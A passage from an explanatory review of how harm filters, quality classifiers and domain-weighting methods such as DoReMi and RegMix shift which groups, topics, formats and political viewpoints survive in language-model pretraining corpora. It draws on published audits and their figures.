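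The quality filter based on OpenWebText, a collection of pages upvoted on Reddit, had about ten times as large an effect in the opposite direction, raising women's share by 3.2 points. The amplification factor was 1.15 for Western women and 0.95 for Western men. The paper gives no reason for this, but it argues that quality filters detect harmful text poorly and that the loss of men is therefore not a side effect of removing harm. That is a fair point about the cause, but a model trains on the text that survives every filter, so a developer who used both this filter and the word list would probably end up with a larger share of women than before.

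The harm-filter figures probably understate how many mentions of people are removed in practice. Stranisci and Hardmeier counted a mention as removed only if a word list or classifier flagged the sentence it appeared in, whereas C4's developers deleted the entire page. The test also covers only people with a Wikidata entry, which leaves out the patients, neighbours and forum users who make up most of the people in web text.

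### The harmful text that stays

A filter that misses part of its target can make the missed part a larger share of the corpus. Stranisci and Hardmeier found this with the quality filters. The OpenWebText filter kept 55% of all sentences but 69.3% of those flagged by any of the word lists or toxicity classifiers, an amplification factor of 1.26. The Wikipedia filter kept 85% of all sentences and 90.5% of the flagged ones, a factor of 1.06. The paper's text gives 93.5% instead of 90.5%, a mismatch that also appears in the 2025 preprint, but flagged text's share rises with either number.

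Harm filters also miss some harmful text. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) measured toxic language in C4 with a list of offensive words and a classifier. The list, which differed from the one used to build C4, matched 0.01% of documents, while the classifier flagged 5.75%. The classifier's figure probably overstates the share of toxic documents, since one flagged sentence was enough to count the whole document. Still, a corpus can be almost free of offensive words and contain plenty of hostile or sexual writing that avoids them. Deas and colleagues found surviving documents containing swear words with altered spellings or asterisks in place of letters.

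*Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) found a related shift within sexual text. In Common Crawl, most of the harmful sexual material was explicit pornography. In C4 and FineWeb, more of it was subtler, such as racy descriptions that sexualise people. Filters that catch only the most explicit vocabulary would be likely to have this effect.

The same audit suggests that filtering does not always reduce the share of text that seriously discusses harmful subjects. Text that discusses a harm without promoting it made up 3.44% of Common Crawl, 6.81% of C4 and 10.63% of FineWeb. Such discussion was more common in the filtered corpora for every type of harm except sexual harm. One likely reason is that filters remove so much spam and broken text that news reports and essays make up a larger share of what remains, even if a word list deletes some of them. For sexual subjects, the word list may delete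 enough discussion to outweigh this effect. The three corpora do not come from the same set of pages, so these figures do not directly measure the effect of filtering.

### A second audit of flagged sentences

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, returned to the August 2024 snapshot with a wider set of identities. They ran four pretraining filters: C4's word list, HateBase, Dolma's toxicity classifier, and HateBERT, a classifier trained further on posts from banned Reddit communities. They also tested three guardrails, models that check the prompts and answers of a chatbot already in use. Their main results cover 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged.

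Within that set, C4's word list flagged 76.8% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. The figures were 61.4% for women and 47.3% for men. The list flagged 99.3% of the sentences that mentioned Central Americans.

Each of these numbers is a share of the sentences that at least one filter flagged, not a removal rate, so it also depends on what the other filters flagged. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 sentences about each of two groups. The filters flag ten sentences about the first group, eight of them because of the word list, and 100 about the second, 50 of them because of the word list. The word list's rate among flagged sentences is 80% for the first group and 50% for the second, but it removed 0.8% of all sentences about the first group and 5% of those about the second. Calculating how filtering changed each group's share of the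 corpus also requires the number of unflagged sentences about each group.

The results are more useful for comparing filters. The paper concludes that all the filters and guardrails flag marginalised groups too often, but its figures for the pretraining filters are mixed. Dolma's classifier flagged 20.5% of the transgender sentences and 23.0% of the cisgender ones, while HateBase flagged 3.5% and 5.7%. HateBERT flagged almost nothing. Only C4's word list showed a large gap by gender or between transgender and cisgender people. The figure for Central Americans may reflect many near-identical pages, such as advertisements, since Dolma's classifier flagged only 8.1% of the same sentences.

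Two linguistics students also read 500 sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that the filters had flagged. For example, they would have kept an explanation of how clinicians examine warts, which Dolma's classifier had flagged. The sample included extra sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so it probably contained more borderline text than a random sample would. The students agreed with each other on 85% of decisions, which is only moderate agreement after accounting for chance.

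### Two reasons for uneven removal

When a filter removes more text about one group than another, there are two possible explanations. The target may really be commoner in text about that group, or the filter may make more mistakes on that group's harmless text. A single formula covers both:

removal rate = b × h + (1 − b) × f

Here b is the fraction of the group's text that is harmful, h is the fraction of that harmful text the filter removes, and f is the false-positive rate, the fraction of harmless text the filter removes.

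Suppose a filter catches 90% of harmful text and wrongly removes 1% of harmless text, regardless of which group the text is about. If 10% of the text about group A and 2% of the text about group B is harmful, the filter removes 9.9% of the text about A and 2.8% of the text about B. A's share of the data falls, but the ratio of harmless text about A to harmless text about B stays the same. Now suppose that only 2% of the text about each group is harmful, but the filter wrongly removes 8.3% of the harmless text about A and still 1% of the harmless text about B. It again removes 9.9% of the text about A, but most of the removed text is now harmless, so A's share of the harmless text falls.

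Removal rates alone don't distinguish these cases, so auditors also have to read samples of both the removed and the surviving text. The difference matters because a more accurate filter would fix the second case but leave the first mostly unchanged.

The evidence on named women suggests that filters flag text about them mainly because it more often contains the content being targeted. Among the Western women named in sentences that the harm filters flagged, the most frequent occupation was pornographic actor, which was not among the five most common for Western women overall. Filters for sexual images have likewise removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women. For documents mentioning lesbians and gay men, Dodge and colleagues' sample suggests that filters remove both targeted content and harmless text, since most of the removed documents were sexual or offensive but a substantial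 minority were not.

The evidence of error is stronger for African American English. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five collections of tweets that people had labelled for hate speech or abuse. The classifiers predicted abuse substantially more often in African American English than in standard American English. This gap could reflect classifier error or a real difference in how abusive the tweets were. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, measured false positives and found that they were common for this dialect. They traced the problem to the training labels, because annotators tended to perceive text with features of the dialect as toxic.

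Xia and colleagues then trained a classifier to detect toxic text while discouraging it from relying on signs of the dialect. False positives fell substantially, and overall accuracy barely changed. If the original classifier had flagged the dialect only because abuse was more common in it, removing those cues should have reduced accuracy more. These experiments used tweets and hate-speech classifiers, so they don't show how large the error would be in a filter for pretraining data.

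The formula also depends on people agreeing about what counts as harmful. Dodge and colleagues give the example of a slur that Black speakers have reclaimed, which is less offensive when a Black speaker uses it. Removing a document that uses the word this way is correct if the developer wants to remove every document containing it, but a mistake if the developer wants to remove only hostile language. Deas and colleagues asked their three native speakers whether documents reinforced stereotypes, and the answers agreed no more often than expected by chance.

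### From a corpus to a model

None of these audits compared models trained on the filtered and unfiltered versions of a corpus. Dodge and colleagues argue that removing text by and about minorities will make models perform poorly on such text, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

The word list directly affected T5, a language model trained on C4. Google built T5's vocabulary from the filtered text, so the vocabulary has no token for "sex", and T5 splits the word into "s" and "ex". This changes how the model receives the word, but not necessarily what it can learn about it.

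Dodge and colleagues also looked for a link between C4's contents and a model's behaviour. They put 294,000 questions to a question-answering model derived from T5. Each question asked it to choose between people of two ethnicities, such as which of two women was a bad driver, without giving any relevant information. The model tended to associate "Jewish" with favourable answers and "Arab" with unfavourable ones. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". The two patterns match, but Dodge and colleagues say they have not shown that one caused the other. They also had no comparable model trained on a version of C4 built without the word-list filter, so the test cannot show whether the filter strengthened the association, weakened it or had no effect.

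## Which topics do quality filters amplify?

Quality filters can change the balance of a corpus much more than harm filters, because they discard much more of it. C4's word list removed 21% of tokens, so it could not have raised any category's share by more than 27%. The filters behind two widely used English corpora, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, remove about 90% of the data, according to Su, Kong and colleagues (2025). A filter that strict can multiply a category's share by up to ten.

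### How two common filters score a page

The FineWeb-Edu filter scores pages for educational value. Penedo and colleagues trained it on ratings from Llama 3 70B, a large language model from Meta. The filter has only about 110 million parameters, which makes it small enough to run on billions of pages. Such a filter can favour some subjects over others even if nobody gives it a list of preferred subjects. A page explaining how kidneys work will usually rate higher than a page of celebrity gossip, however well written the gossip is.

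The DCLM filter, often called DCLM-fasttext after the software it uses, instead uses single words and pairs of neighbouring words to estimate whether a page came from a reference set or from the ordinary web. The reference set is mostly conversations with GPT-4, an OpenAI model, along with answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, worked out what a classifier of this second type rewards. If it is as accurate as possible, and trains on equal numbers of reference and web documents, its score for a document is:

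score = p(reference) / (p(reference) + p(web))

The filter ranks a document by the ratio of how likely such a document is in the reference set to how likely it is on the web. Suppose recipes make up 4% of the reference set and 8% of the web, while Latin grammar makes up 0.2% and 0.02%. Judged by subject alone, a recipe would score 4/(4 + 8) = 0.33 and a grammar lesson 0.2/(0.2 + 0.02) = 0.91, even though the reference set contains 20 times as many recipes. A developer therefore can't predict which topics a filter will amplify just by listing what is common in the reference set.

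For the same reason, a strict filter can discard text that resembles part of its own reference set. Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on increasingly strict selections from RedPajama-V2. One of their reference sets was OpenOrca, a collection of instructions and answers produced with GPT models. Models trained on the strictest selections got better at exam questions but predicted OpenOrca's text less well than a model trained on unfiltered data. The researchers then divided another reference set, KnowledgePile, into ten parts by score. Stricter filtering made models better at predicting the highest-scoring part and much worse at predicting the lowest-scoring part. The low-scoring documents looked the most like ordinary web pages.

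### Topics and formats

In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) measured what both filters select from the same pool of text. The pool held 200 billion tokens from Common Crawl, after rule-based cleaning and deduplication. They devised 24 topics, which describe a page's subject, and 24 formats, which describe its type. For instance, an online recipe has the topic "food and dining" and the format "tutorial".

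Llama 3.1 405B, a very large language model, labeled about 80,000 pages by topic and format, and two small classifiers were then trained to imitate it. When the large model was at least 75% confident, the classifiers matched 93.5% of its topic labels and 91.8% of its format labels. Each page gets only one topic and one format, so an article about a football club's finances has to count as either business or sport.

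The researchers ran each filter on the pool and kept the highest-scoring 30 billion tokens, or 15% of the pool, so no amplification factor can exceed about 6.7. Comparing the selected text with the pool reveals the filter's implicit mixture, meaning the domain shares it produces without anyone setting them. The table shows amplification factors for some categories.

| Category | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM-fasttext |
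|---|---|---|
| *Topics* | | |
| History | 4.0 | 1.4 |
| Software development | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Art and design | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Fashion and beauty | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| *Formats* | | |
| Technical documentation | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| Question-and-answer forums | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| Creative writing | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| Audio transcripts | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| User reviews | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Spam and advertisements | 0.2 | 0.6 |

FineWeb-Edu changed the mix of topics more. Besides history, which here includes geography and archaeology, it amplified science and technology by a factor of 3.8, health by 2.2 and religion by 1.7. It cut entertainment to 0.2 of its previous share. Since it kept 15% of the text overall, it kept about 57% of the science and technology text and about 3% of the entertainment text. The ratio of science and technology to entertainment rose roughly 19-fold.

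DCLM-fasttext had milder effects on topics than FineWeb-Edu, though it still amplified politics by a factor of 1.6. It raised the share of a wider range of formats, amplifying comment sections by a factor of 1.5, and kept far more text about entertainment and games than FineWeb-Edu did. The two filters differ most strikingly on creative writing (stories, chapters of novels, poems and song lyrics), which made up 1.9% of the pool, 1.3% of FineWeb-Edu's selection and 5.4% of DCLM-fasttext's. A developer choosing between these filters is therefore also choosing whether to train on about four times as much creative writing, probably without having thought about it.

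### How much of the benefit comes from the mixture?

A quality filter changes how much text comes from each domain and also picks particular documents within each domain. To separate these effects, Wettig and colleagues kept a filter's domain proportions but chose documents at random within each domain. For example, if 10% of the text a filter selected was about health, they trained a model on data that was also 10% health, without selecting for better health pages.

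They trained models with about 1.4 billion parameters on 29 billion tokens each, and averaged their scores on nine tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Training data | Copying FineWeb-Edu | Copying DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of the pool | 51.6 | 51.6 |
| Filter's topic shares only | 52.4 | 51.8 |
| Filter's format shares only | 52.5 | 52.0 |
| Filter's topic and format shares | 53.8 | 52.8 |
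| The filter itself | 54.2 | 55.1 |

The combined topic and format mixture recovered 84% of FineWeb-Edu's gain over the random sample, but only 35% of DCLM-fasttext's. Amplifying some domains therefore accounts for most of FineWeb-Edu's improvement on these tests. DCLM-fasttext depends more on which documents it picks within a domain, perhaps because it avoids documents with spelling mistakes or factual errors that the 24 topics and formats don't capture.

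The 84% figure is imprecise because FineWeb-Edu's whole gain was only 2.6 points, so a change of 0.1 points in one score would move the percentage by about four percentage points. It also covers only test scores. Wettig and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well, on held-out pages from the pool. Perplexity was 12.1 for the model trained on a random sample, 12.9 for the one trained on FineWeb-Edu's implicit mixture and 14.7 for the one trained on its actual selection. The mixture reproduced most of the gain in test scores but less than a third of the rise in perplexity. Most of the filter's effect on how well the model predicts ordinary web text came from which pages it selected within domains, and a count of topics would miss this.

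Wettig and colleagues conclude that "data quality" depends on the tests a developer cares about. FineWeb-Edu raised scores on MMLU, a set of exam questions on academic and professional subjects, from 30.3 to 34.3. It lowered scores on HellaSwag, which asks how everyday situations are likely to continue, from 57.5 to 56.0. When the researchers searched for the best mixture for each test, the MMLU mixture was heavy in science, history and health, while the HellaSwag mixture favoured home and hobbies, fashion and tutorials. FineWeb-Edu had removed nearly all the fashion pages.

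Nait Saada and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They think quality classifiers mostly measure similarity of style and subject. To make text whose quality was easy to rank, they shuffled the words in some fraction of the documents. Models trained on cleaner versions of this text usually predicted the messier versions better than models trained on those messier versions. This pattern disappeared when they repeated the comparison with groups of documents ranked by a quality classifier. Documents with middling scores were often more useful training data than the top 5%, possibly because they were more varied.

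### A classifier that mistook length for quality

A classifier can use any feature that separates its reference set from the web, even one unrelated to quality. OpenOrca's documents are shorter than typical web pages, and Nait Saada and colleagues found that a classifier trained on OpenOrca gave short documents higher scores. Changing the range of lengths in the reference examples did not remove this bias. It disappeared only when the researchers also chose shorter web pages as the examples of ordinary text, so that length no longer distinguished the two groups. A classifier trained on KnowledgePile had no such bias.

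Other filters favour longer text. In *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024), longer pages scored higher with all four quality classifiers tested, which used Wikipedia, books or pages linked from Reddit or Wikipedia as their reference sets. Length matters for themes because some kinds of writing are longer than others. A filter that favours short text would tend to remove essays and court judgments, while one that favours long text would tend to remove product descriptions and brief forum replies.

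### Whose pages score well?

Groups of people differ in what they write about and at what length, so a filter can favour some groups without any information about who wrote a page. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) tested this with about 910,000 articles from high-school newspapers across the United States and a replica of the quality filter that OpenAI used for GPT-3. The filter was more likely to rate articles as high quality if they came from schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. A topic centred on Donald Trump and elections was also associated with scores about 35 percentage points higher. If student papers in some areas cover national politics more and school events less, this scoring difference alone would favour those papers.

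Lucy and colleagues studied a much wider range of writers. They found 10.3 million websites in Common Crawl with an "about" page, where people or organisations describe themselves, and took one other page at random from each site. They extracted each site's main topics and its owner's occupation and country from these descriptions. They then applied ten filters: four quality classifiers, a filter that measures how predictable a page is to a simple language model trained on Wikipedia, a set of cleaning rules and four English detectors.

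One study tested each quality classifier at two settings. The strict setting kept only the top-scoring 10% of pages, so a neutral filter would keep 10% of each group's pages. The classifier trained on pages linked from Reddit kept 32% of pages from news and media sites, 43% of those by game developers and 34% of those by software engineers, which correspond to amplification factors of 3.2, 4.3 and 3.4. The lenient setting removed only the bottom-scoring 10% of pages. The same classifier then removed 31% of pages by home inspectors and 26% of those by estate agents, which would give factors of 0.77 and 0.82.

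The classifier trained on Wikipedia favoured different people. It kept about a third of pages by sopranos and by orchestral conductors at its strict setting, and removed about a fifth of pages by wedding planners and by dental assistants at its lenient setting. This probably reflects Wikipedia's extensive coverage of music and the arts. All five model-based quality filters gave somewhat lower scores to pages by people in less prestigious occupations, but the relationship was weak.

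These gaps tended to be wider among pages that used more of an occupation's vocabulary. Such pages scored even higher in occupations that a filter already favoured, but no higher, or even lower, in the lowest-scoring occupations. A filter may therefore give its lowest scores to the text that would teach a model most about those jobs.

Nearly all the filters favoured individuals' sites over organisations' sites, even when the sites covered the same subject. The researchers had predicted the opposite, since organisations can pay editors, but organisations' pages were shorter and more repetitive, with more strings that weren't words.

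### Regions

Several filters gave low scores to pages from Asia. The Gopher cleaning rules removed 31% of pages from Eastern Asia and 26% of those from Northern Europe. One English detector, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe.

Subject matter again explains part of the difference. About 29% of the Eastern Asian websites fell into a single topic group, manufacturing and equipment, which most filters scored poorly. Lucy and colleagues estimated the effects of topic, region, length and type of owner together, and found that many topics affected scores more than region did, particularly for the quality classifiers. However, the English detectors still scored Asian pages lowest after the researchers accounted for topic. Some of those pages contained Chinese or another language, and the detectors sometimes failed to recognise English text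 full of local names.

The study found no significant relationship between a country's economic output and its scores. This doesn't contradict the result on American school newspapers, because scores can differ between neighbourhoods in one country without matching differences between countries.

These figures are for each filter applied separately to sites that have an "about" page and had already passed a loose test for English. They show what each filter selects for, but not what a whole pipeline would remove.

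### The same filter design in another language

The method behind FineWeb-Edu can amplify different topics when developers rebuild it for another language. Negoiță, Masala and Rebedea (2025), in *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering*, had a language model rate about a million Romanian web pages on FineWeb-Edu's educational scale. They trained a small classifier on the ratings, kept pages that scored at least 3.5 out of 5, and sorted those pages into Wettig and colleagues' topics.

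Before filtering, food and dining made up a similar share of the Romanian and English text. Filtering raised that share in Romanian and lowered it in English. The filtered Romanian text also had much less science, mathematics and technology than the filtered English text, and more finance and business. This may be because there are fewer Romanian science pages to find, or because the model rating the Romanian pages scored recipes more highly. Different classifiers assigned the topics in the two languages, so some of the gap may come from labelling. A developer can't assume that a filter will have the same effects in other languages as it does in English.

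### How much does filtering narrow a corpus?

*CuraWeb*, a paper from the Chinese company Meituan, compares the spread of topics in several finished corpora by sorting 50 million documents from each into 26 broad subjects. The three largest subjects made up 48.2% of FineWeb-Edu but 26.5% of CuraWeb, the corpus Meituan built to preserve variety.

They also calculated the entropy of each corpus's subject distribution, which is highest when all subjects are equally common. An entropy of H bits is equivalent to an even spread over 2^H subjects, so their figures come to about 22 subjects for Common Crawl, 20 each for DCLM and CuraWeb, and 13 for FineWeb-Edu. This fits the finding that FineWeb-Edu's filter changes topics more than DCLM's does. With a finer division into 105 subjects, DCLM was more varied than Common Crawl, at about 70 equally common subjects against 60. A filter can spread a corpus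 more evenly across subjects if it mainly removes text on subjects that dominate the web.

The comparison is weak because the corpora also differ in their sources and cleaning, and because the company was evaluating its own product against competitors. But CuraWeb's developers also compared the text before and after each step of their own pipeline. One filter, which checked writing, coherence, completeness and safety, removed far more than average from games, online communities, adult content and reference material, and almost nothing from religion or clothing. Most rejected pages had garbled or broken text, so this unevenness seems to reflect how cleanly pages on different subjects can be copied from the web. All the filtering and duplicate removal before the last two steps barely changed the entropy. It fell mainly when the developers began selecting for knowledge, educational value, helpfulness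 and reasoning.

The developers also found that a common cleaning rule against pages with too few letters deleted mathematics, because formulas are mostly symbols. They relaxed that rule and exempted pages on mathematics, science and computer code from all the cleaning rules.

### Political viewpoints

A filter that amplifies politics need not favour one side. The best evidence comes from Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), who found in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* that differently curated corpora lean in much the same directions. They sampled documents from four pretraining corpora: The Pile, RefinedWeb, and the two mixtures behind Olmo 3 (Dolma 3 and Dolmino 3). They used language models to find political documents and record the positions these supported on eight issues, including migration, welfare and the environment. They calculated a corpus's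 stance on each issue as the number of supporting documents minus the number of opposing ones, divided by the total of both.

All four corpora leaned the same way on each of the eight issues, and their stances had an average correlation of 0.96 across those issues. Ceron and colleagues infer that curation has only a limited effect on a corpus's overall political orientation. This challenges the idea that filtering routinely shifts viewpoints. It also fits the other evidence on quality filters, which mostly concerns how much text there is on a subject rather than the balance of opinion within it.

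Correlation does not measure how strong the stances are, though. If every stance in one corpus were twice as strong as in another, the correlation would still be 1. Ceron and colleagues found that the strength differed significantly between corpora on foreign and economic policy. The ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents also differed, from 2.55 in The Pile to 1.66 in Dolmino 3.

The Pile and Dolmino 3 also come from very different sources, so the gap between them is weak evidence about filtering. Dolma 3 is a closer comparison, because it comes from the same project as Dolmino 3 and is less heavily filtered. The ratios for Dolma 3 and Dolmino 3 were nearly equal, at 1.77 and 1.66, while the share of documents with a political leaning was 6.0% in Dolma 3 and 4.9% in Dolmino 3. These figures are consistent with filtering changing the amount of political text more than its balance.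 But the two corpora also mix sources differently, and Ceron and colleagues did not compare any one corpus before and after a filter. A particular filter could still shift the balance of opinion on a narrower question outside the eight broad issues.

The same researchers tested whether models' opinions match their training data. They gave models trained on these corpora 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, with 72 versions of each statement and prompt, and collected 30 answers to each version. The models' stances had an average correlation of 0.88 with those of their training data, and the match was already strong in the Olmo 3 base model. For Pythia, the model trained on The Pile, the correlation was 0.66 and not statistically significant, partly because many of its answers were unusable. The corpora are similar enough that a model trained on one would probably match the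 others almost as well, so the correlation can't show that a difference between corpora would produce a difference between models.

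## What do chosen domain weights amplify?

A quality filter changes domain shares as a side effect of scoring pages. Many developers also choose the shares directly, by searching for the domain weights that give a model the lowest loss or the best benchmark scores. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) notes that the usual measure of success is loss on held-out text. Such a search doesn't measure the weights' other effects, such as changes in how much of the training text is about medicine or how much is pornography.

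### DoReMi

*DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early and influential method of this kind and applied it to the Pile, whose makers had set the weights for its 22 domains by judgement.

They first trained a reference model with 280 million parameters on the default weights. Its loss on each domain gives a baseline for how predictable that domain is. They then trained a proxy model of the same size and repeatedly compared the two models' losses. The proxy's extra loss on a domain is called its excess loss. A high excess loss suggests that the text is learnable, since the reference model learned it, but that the proxy has not learned it yet. At each step, the method updates every domain's weight:

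new weight ∝ old weight × e^(excess loss)

Suppose web pages and court opinions start with equal weights and have excess losses of 0.5 and 0.1. One update makes the weight of web pages about 1.5 times that of court opinions. The software then rescales the weights to sum to one and mixes in a very small equal share for every domain so that no weight reaches zero. The proxy's errors count in proportion to these weights, so its training focuses on the domains where its excess loss is highest. The researchers averaged the weights over the whole run and trained a model with eight billion parameters on text sampled in those proportions.

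They repeated the search with one-billion-parameter reference and proxy models. The table shows some of the resulting weights, with amplification factors in brackets.

| Domain | Default weight | Chosen with 280M proxy | Chosen with 1B proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl pages | 11.2% | 60.6% (5.4) | 12.0% (1.1) |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 12.5% | 10.2% (0.8) | 32.9% (2.6) |
| YouTube subtitles | 0.4% | 5.0% (12) | 1.6% (3.8) |
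| Philosophy papers | 0.3% | 2.7% (10) | 0.6% (2.3) |
| Wikipedia | 9.2% | 7.0% (0.8) | 9.6% (1.0) |
| Biomedical abstracts | 8.5% | 1.1% (0.1) | 14.6% (1.7) |
| Biomedical papers | 10.7% | 0.5% (0.04) | 1.5% (0.1) |
| Court opinions | 3.9% | 0.4% (0.1) | 1.5% (0.4) |

Biomedical abstracts and papers together fell from 19% of the mixture to 1.6% with the smaller proxy, but only to 16% with the larger one. Both sets of weights improved the final model's average accuracy on five question-answering and word-prediction tests, from 20.0% with the default weights to 26.6% with the smaller proxy's weights and 22.4% with the larger proxy's. Both also lowered loss on all 22 domains. A developer could therefore defend either mixture by its results, even though one contains ten times as much biomedical text as the other. Xie and colleagues suggest that the search may have several local optima.

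Their results also show that giving a domain a smaller share of the training data does not always make the model worse at predicting it. With the smaller proxy's weights, the final model trained on 96% less text from biomedical papers than the default model did, yet it predicted such papers better. The researchers suggest that very predictable and very noisy text needs few examples, and that training on other domains can help. But better prediction does not show how often the model would bring up medicine when the context leaves the subject open.

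The weights also depend on how long the search runs. In DoReMi, they changed quickly for the first 50,000 of 200,000 steps, so a shorter run would give a different average. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) reports that weights found this way can fluctuate substantially, because large training runs usually use each text only once and the loss measurements are noisy.

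### Searching with hundreds of small models

In *RegMix*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) replaced DoReMi's long proxy run with many short ones. They trained 512 models, each with a million parameters, on random mixtures of 17 domains from the Pile. They then fitted a regression to predict loss from the domain weights and searched for the mixture with the lowest predicted loss. This method assumes that mixtures rank in the same order for tiny models as for large ones. In a check on 64 models with a billion parameters each, the predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.97.

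The search chose weights to minimize loss on the Pile's Common Crawl pages, because that loss tracked most benchmark scores. It gave those pages 87% of the mixture, compared with 14% under the default weights. It also raised the share of chat logs from a technical-support channel from 0.9% to 6.4%, and cut computer code from 5.4% to almost nothing. None of the 14 tests used to compare mixtures was a programming test, so the scores could not show whether the model had become worse at writing code.

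The search for Olmo 3's domain weights followed the same pattern. *Olmix* (Chen, Lo and colleagues, 2026) validated its mixing method at scale for that model.

Wettig and colleagues applied RegMix to their 24 topics and 24 formats, but optimized for benchmark questions instead of web text. For each set of categories, they trained 512 models with 50 million parameters on a billion tokens each. They measured each model's loss on the correct answers to questions from MMLU (exam questions) and HellaSwag (everyday situations). They then fitted a regression for each test and ran 15 rounds of search, each with half a million random mixtures, starting each round near the best mixtures found so far.

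The table shows what the best mixtures amplified. A factor of 0.0 means that almost none of the category remained.

| Category | Tuned for MMLU | Tuned for HellaSwag | Tuned for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Topics* | | | |
| Science and technology | 6.4 | 0.5 | 6.1 |
| History | 3.0 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Health | 2.2 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Home and hobbies | 0.2 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| Adult content | 0.0 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
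| Sports and fitness | 0.0 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Social life | 0.0 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Literature | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| *Formats* | | | |
| Academic writing | 6.2 | 0.7 | 6.3 |
| Tutorials | 1.5 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Creative writing | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The regression favours a topic if models trained on more of it gave higher probabilities to the right answers. Science pages help with MMLU's exam questions, while pages about friendship and family mostly take up tokens that could have gone to science. For HellaSwag, a page about fixing a tap is more useful than one about cell biology. The original pool had about 1.4 tokens on home and hobbies for every token on science and technology. That ratio was 0.04 in the MMLU mixture and seven in the HellaSwag mixture.

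Wettig and colleagues do not explain why tuning for HellaSwag amplified adult content. Such text may help a model predict physical situations because it describes bodies and movement. The increase could also be due to chance. Adult pages made up only 1.1% of the pool, so changing their share probably has little effect on the loss, and the researchers warn that the predicted mixtures are sensitive to noise. In either case, nothing in the search discouraged adult content, because the target did not penalize it.

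These large changes in content produced fairly small gains in test scores. The MMLU topic mixture raised the MMLU score from 30.3 to 32.3 and lowered the HellaSwag score from 57.5 to 52.7.

Domain weights can also shift the balance of viewpoints, although random sampling within a domain leaves the ratios inside it unchanged. Suppose most stories about dangerous AI appear on entertainment pages and most technical writing about AI on science pages. The MMLU mixture would cut the ratio of stories to technical writing to about an eighth of its original value, while the HellaSwag mixture would raise it by about a fifth, so a developer's choice of test alone could change how a corpus portrays AI.

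### Limits on the search

The researchers capped the search's amplification of any topic or format at 6.5 times, just below the point where they would have had to repeat text. Science and technology reached 6.4 times in the MMLU mixture, so it might well have gone higher without the cap. A longer training run would use more of the pool and so need a tighter limit.

They also added a penalty for moving away from the original mixture:

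penalty = 0.002 × the sum over all domains of (old share × log(old share / new share))

The penalty grows without limit as any domain's share approaches zero, so in principle it protects small domains from disappearing. In practice, the coefficient is so small that cutting social life from 4.8% to 0.1% adds less than 0.001 to the predicted loss, which a slight improvement on the exam questions would outweigh. The researchers added the penalty to stop the search from giving different answers depending on its random seed and settings, not to preserve particular themes.

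Limits on individual topics and formats do not limit their combinations. Wettig and colleagues combined the two sets of weights by multiplying them. Science made up 25.5% of the topic mixture tuned for both tests, and academic writing 16.9% of the format mixture, so the target for academic writing about science was 4.3%. When a target like this exceeded the available text, they used all of it and increased the share of everything else to compensate.

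Explicit weights can also override the mix of topics and formats that a quality filter implicitly produces. In another experiment, the researchers fixed the number of tokens from each combination of topic and format, then used FineWeb-Edu's filter to choose the best pages within each one. The average score was 56.2, compared with 54.2 for the filter alone. At least on these tests, the filter's benefits therefore did not require its own mix of topics and formats.

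### What mixing laws predict

Data mixing laws are formulas that predict a model's loss from its domain weights. Researchers fit them to small training runs to compare mixtures without training a large model on each. For example, such a formula might predict how much a model's loss on legal text will rise if the developer halves the share of court opinions.

The simplest version would predict a domain's loss from its own share alone. Liu and colleagues found that this nearly worked for a domain of generated mathematics problems, but not for most others, because training on one domain affects performance on another. Wettig and colleagues compared mixing laws with their regression on 50 mixtures not used to fit either method. The correlation between predicted and actual rankings was 0.70 to 0.91 for the laws and 0.86 to 0.94 for the regression, depending on the test and the set of domains.

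Neither method predicts how often a model will express a theme. A law could predict equal loss on news articles for two mixtures, but the resulting models could still differ in whom they describe as criminals. However, researchers can fit a regression to any score they can measure on the small models. They could have each of the 512 models continue a set of prompts, count how often the continuations were toxic, and look for a mixture that gave low toxicity and a high MMLU score. The small models would have to be capable enough to show the behaviour, which might rule out models with a million parameters.

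### Amplifying a theme without changing its share

A developer can also give some text more influence by making the model adjust more strongly to its errors on that text. In *Beyond Data Schedule*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared this with changing the mixture. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on seven parts general knowledge to one part mathematics. Doubling the weight of errors on mathematics, without changing the training text, raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 27.7 to 38.6 and the MMLU score from 31.4 to 32.3.

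An automated version of the method sets each domain's error weight in proportion to 1/√loss. A domain with four times the loss of another gets half the weight, so the method favours predictable text. In the mathematics experiment, the weight for mathematics ended up about 2.4 times the weight for general knowledge.

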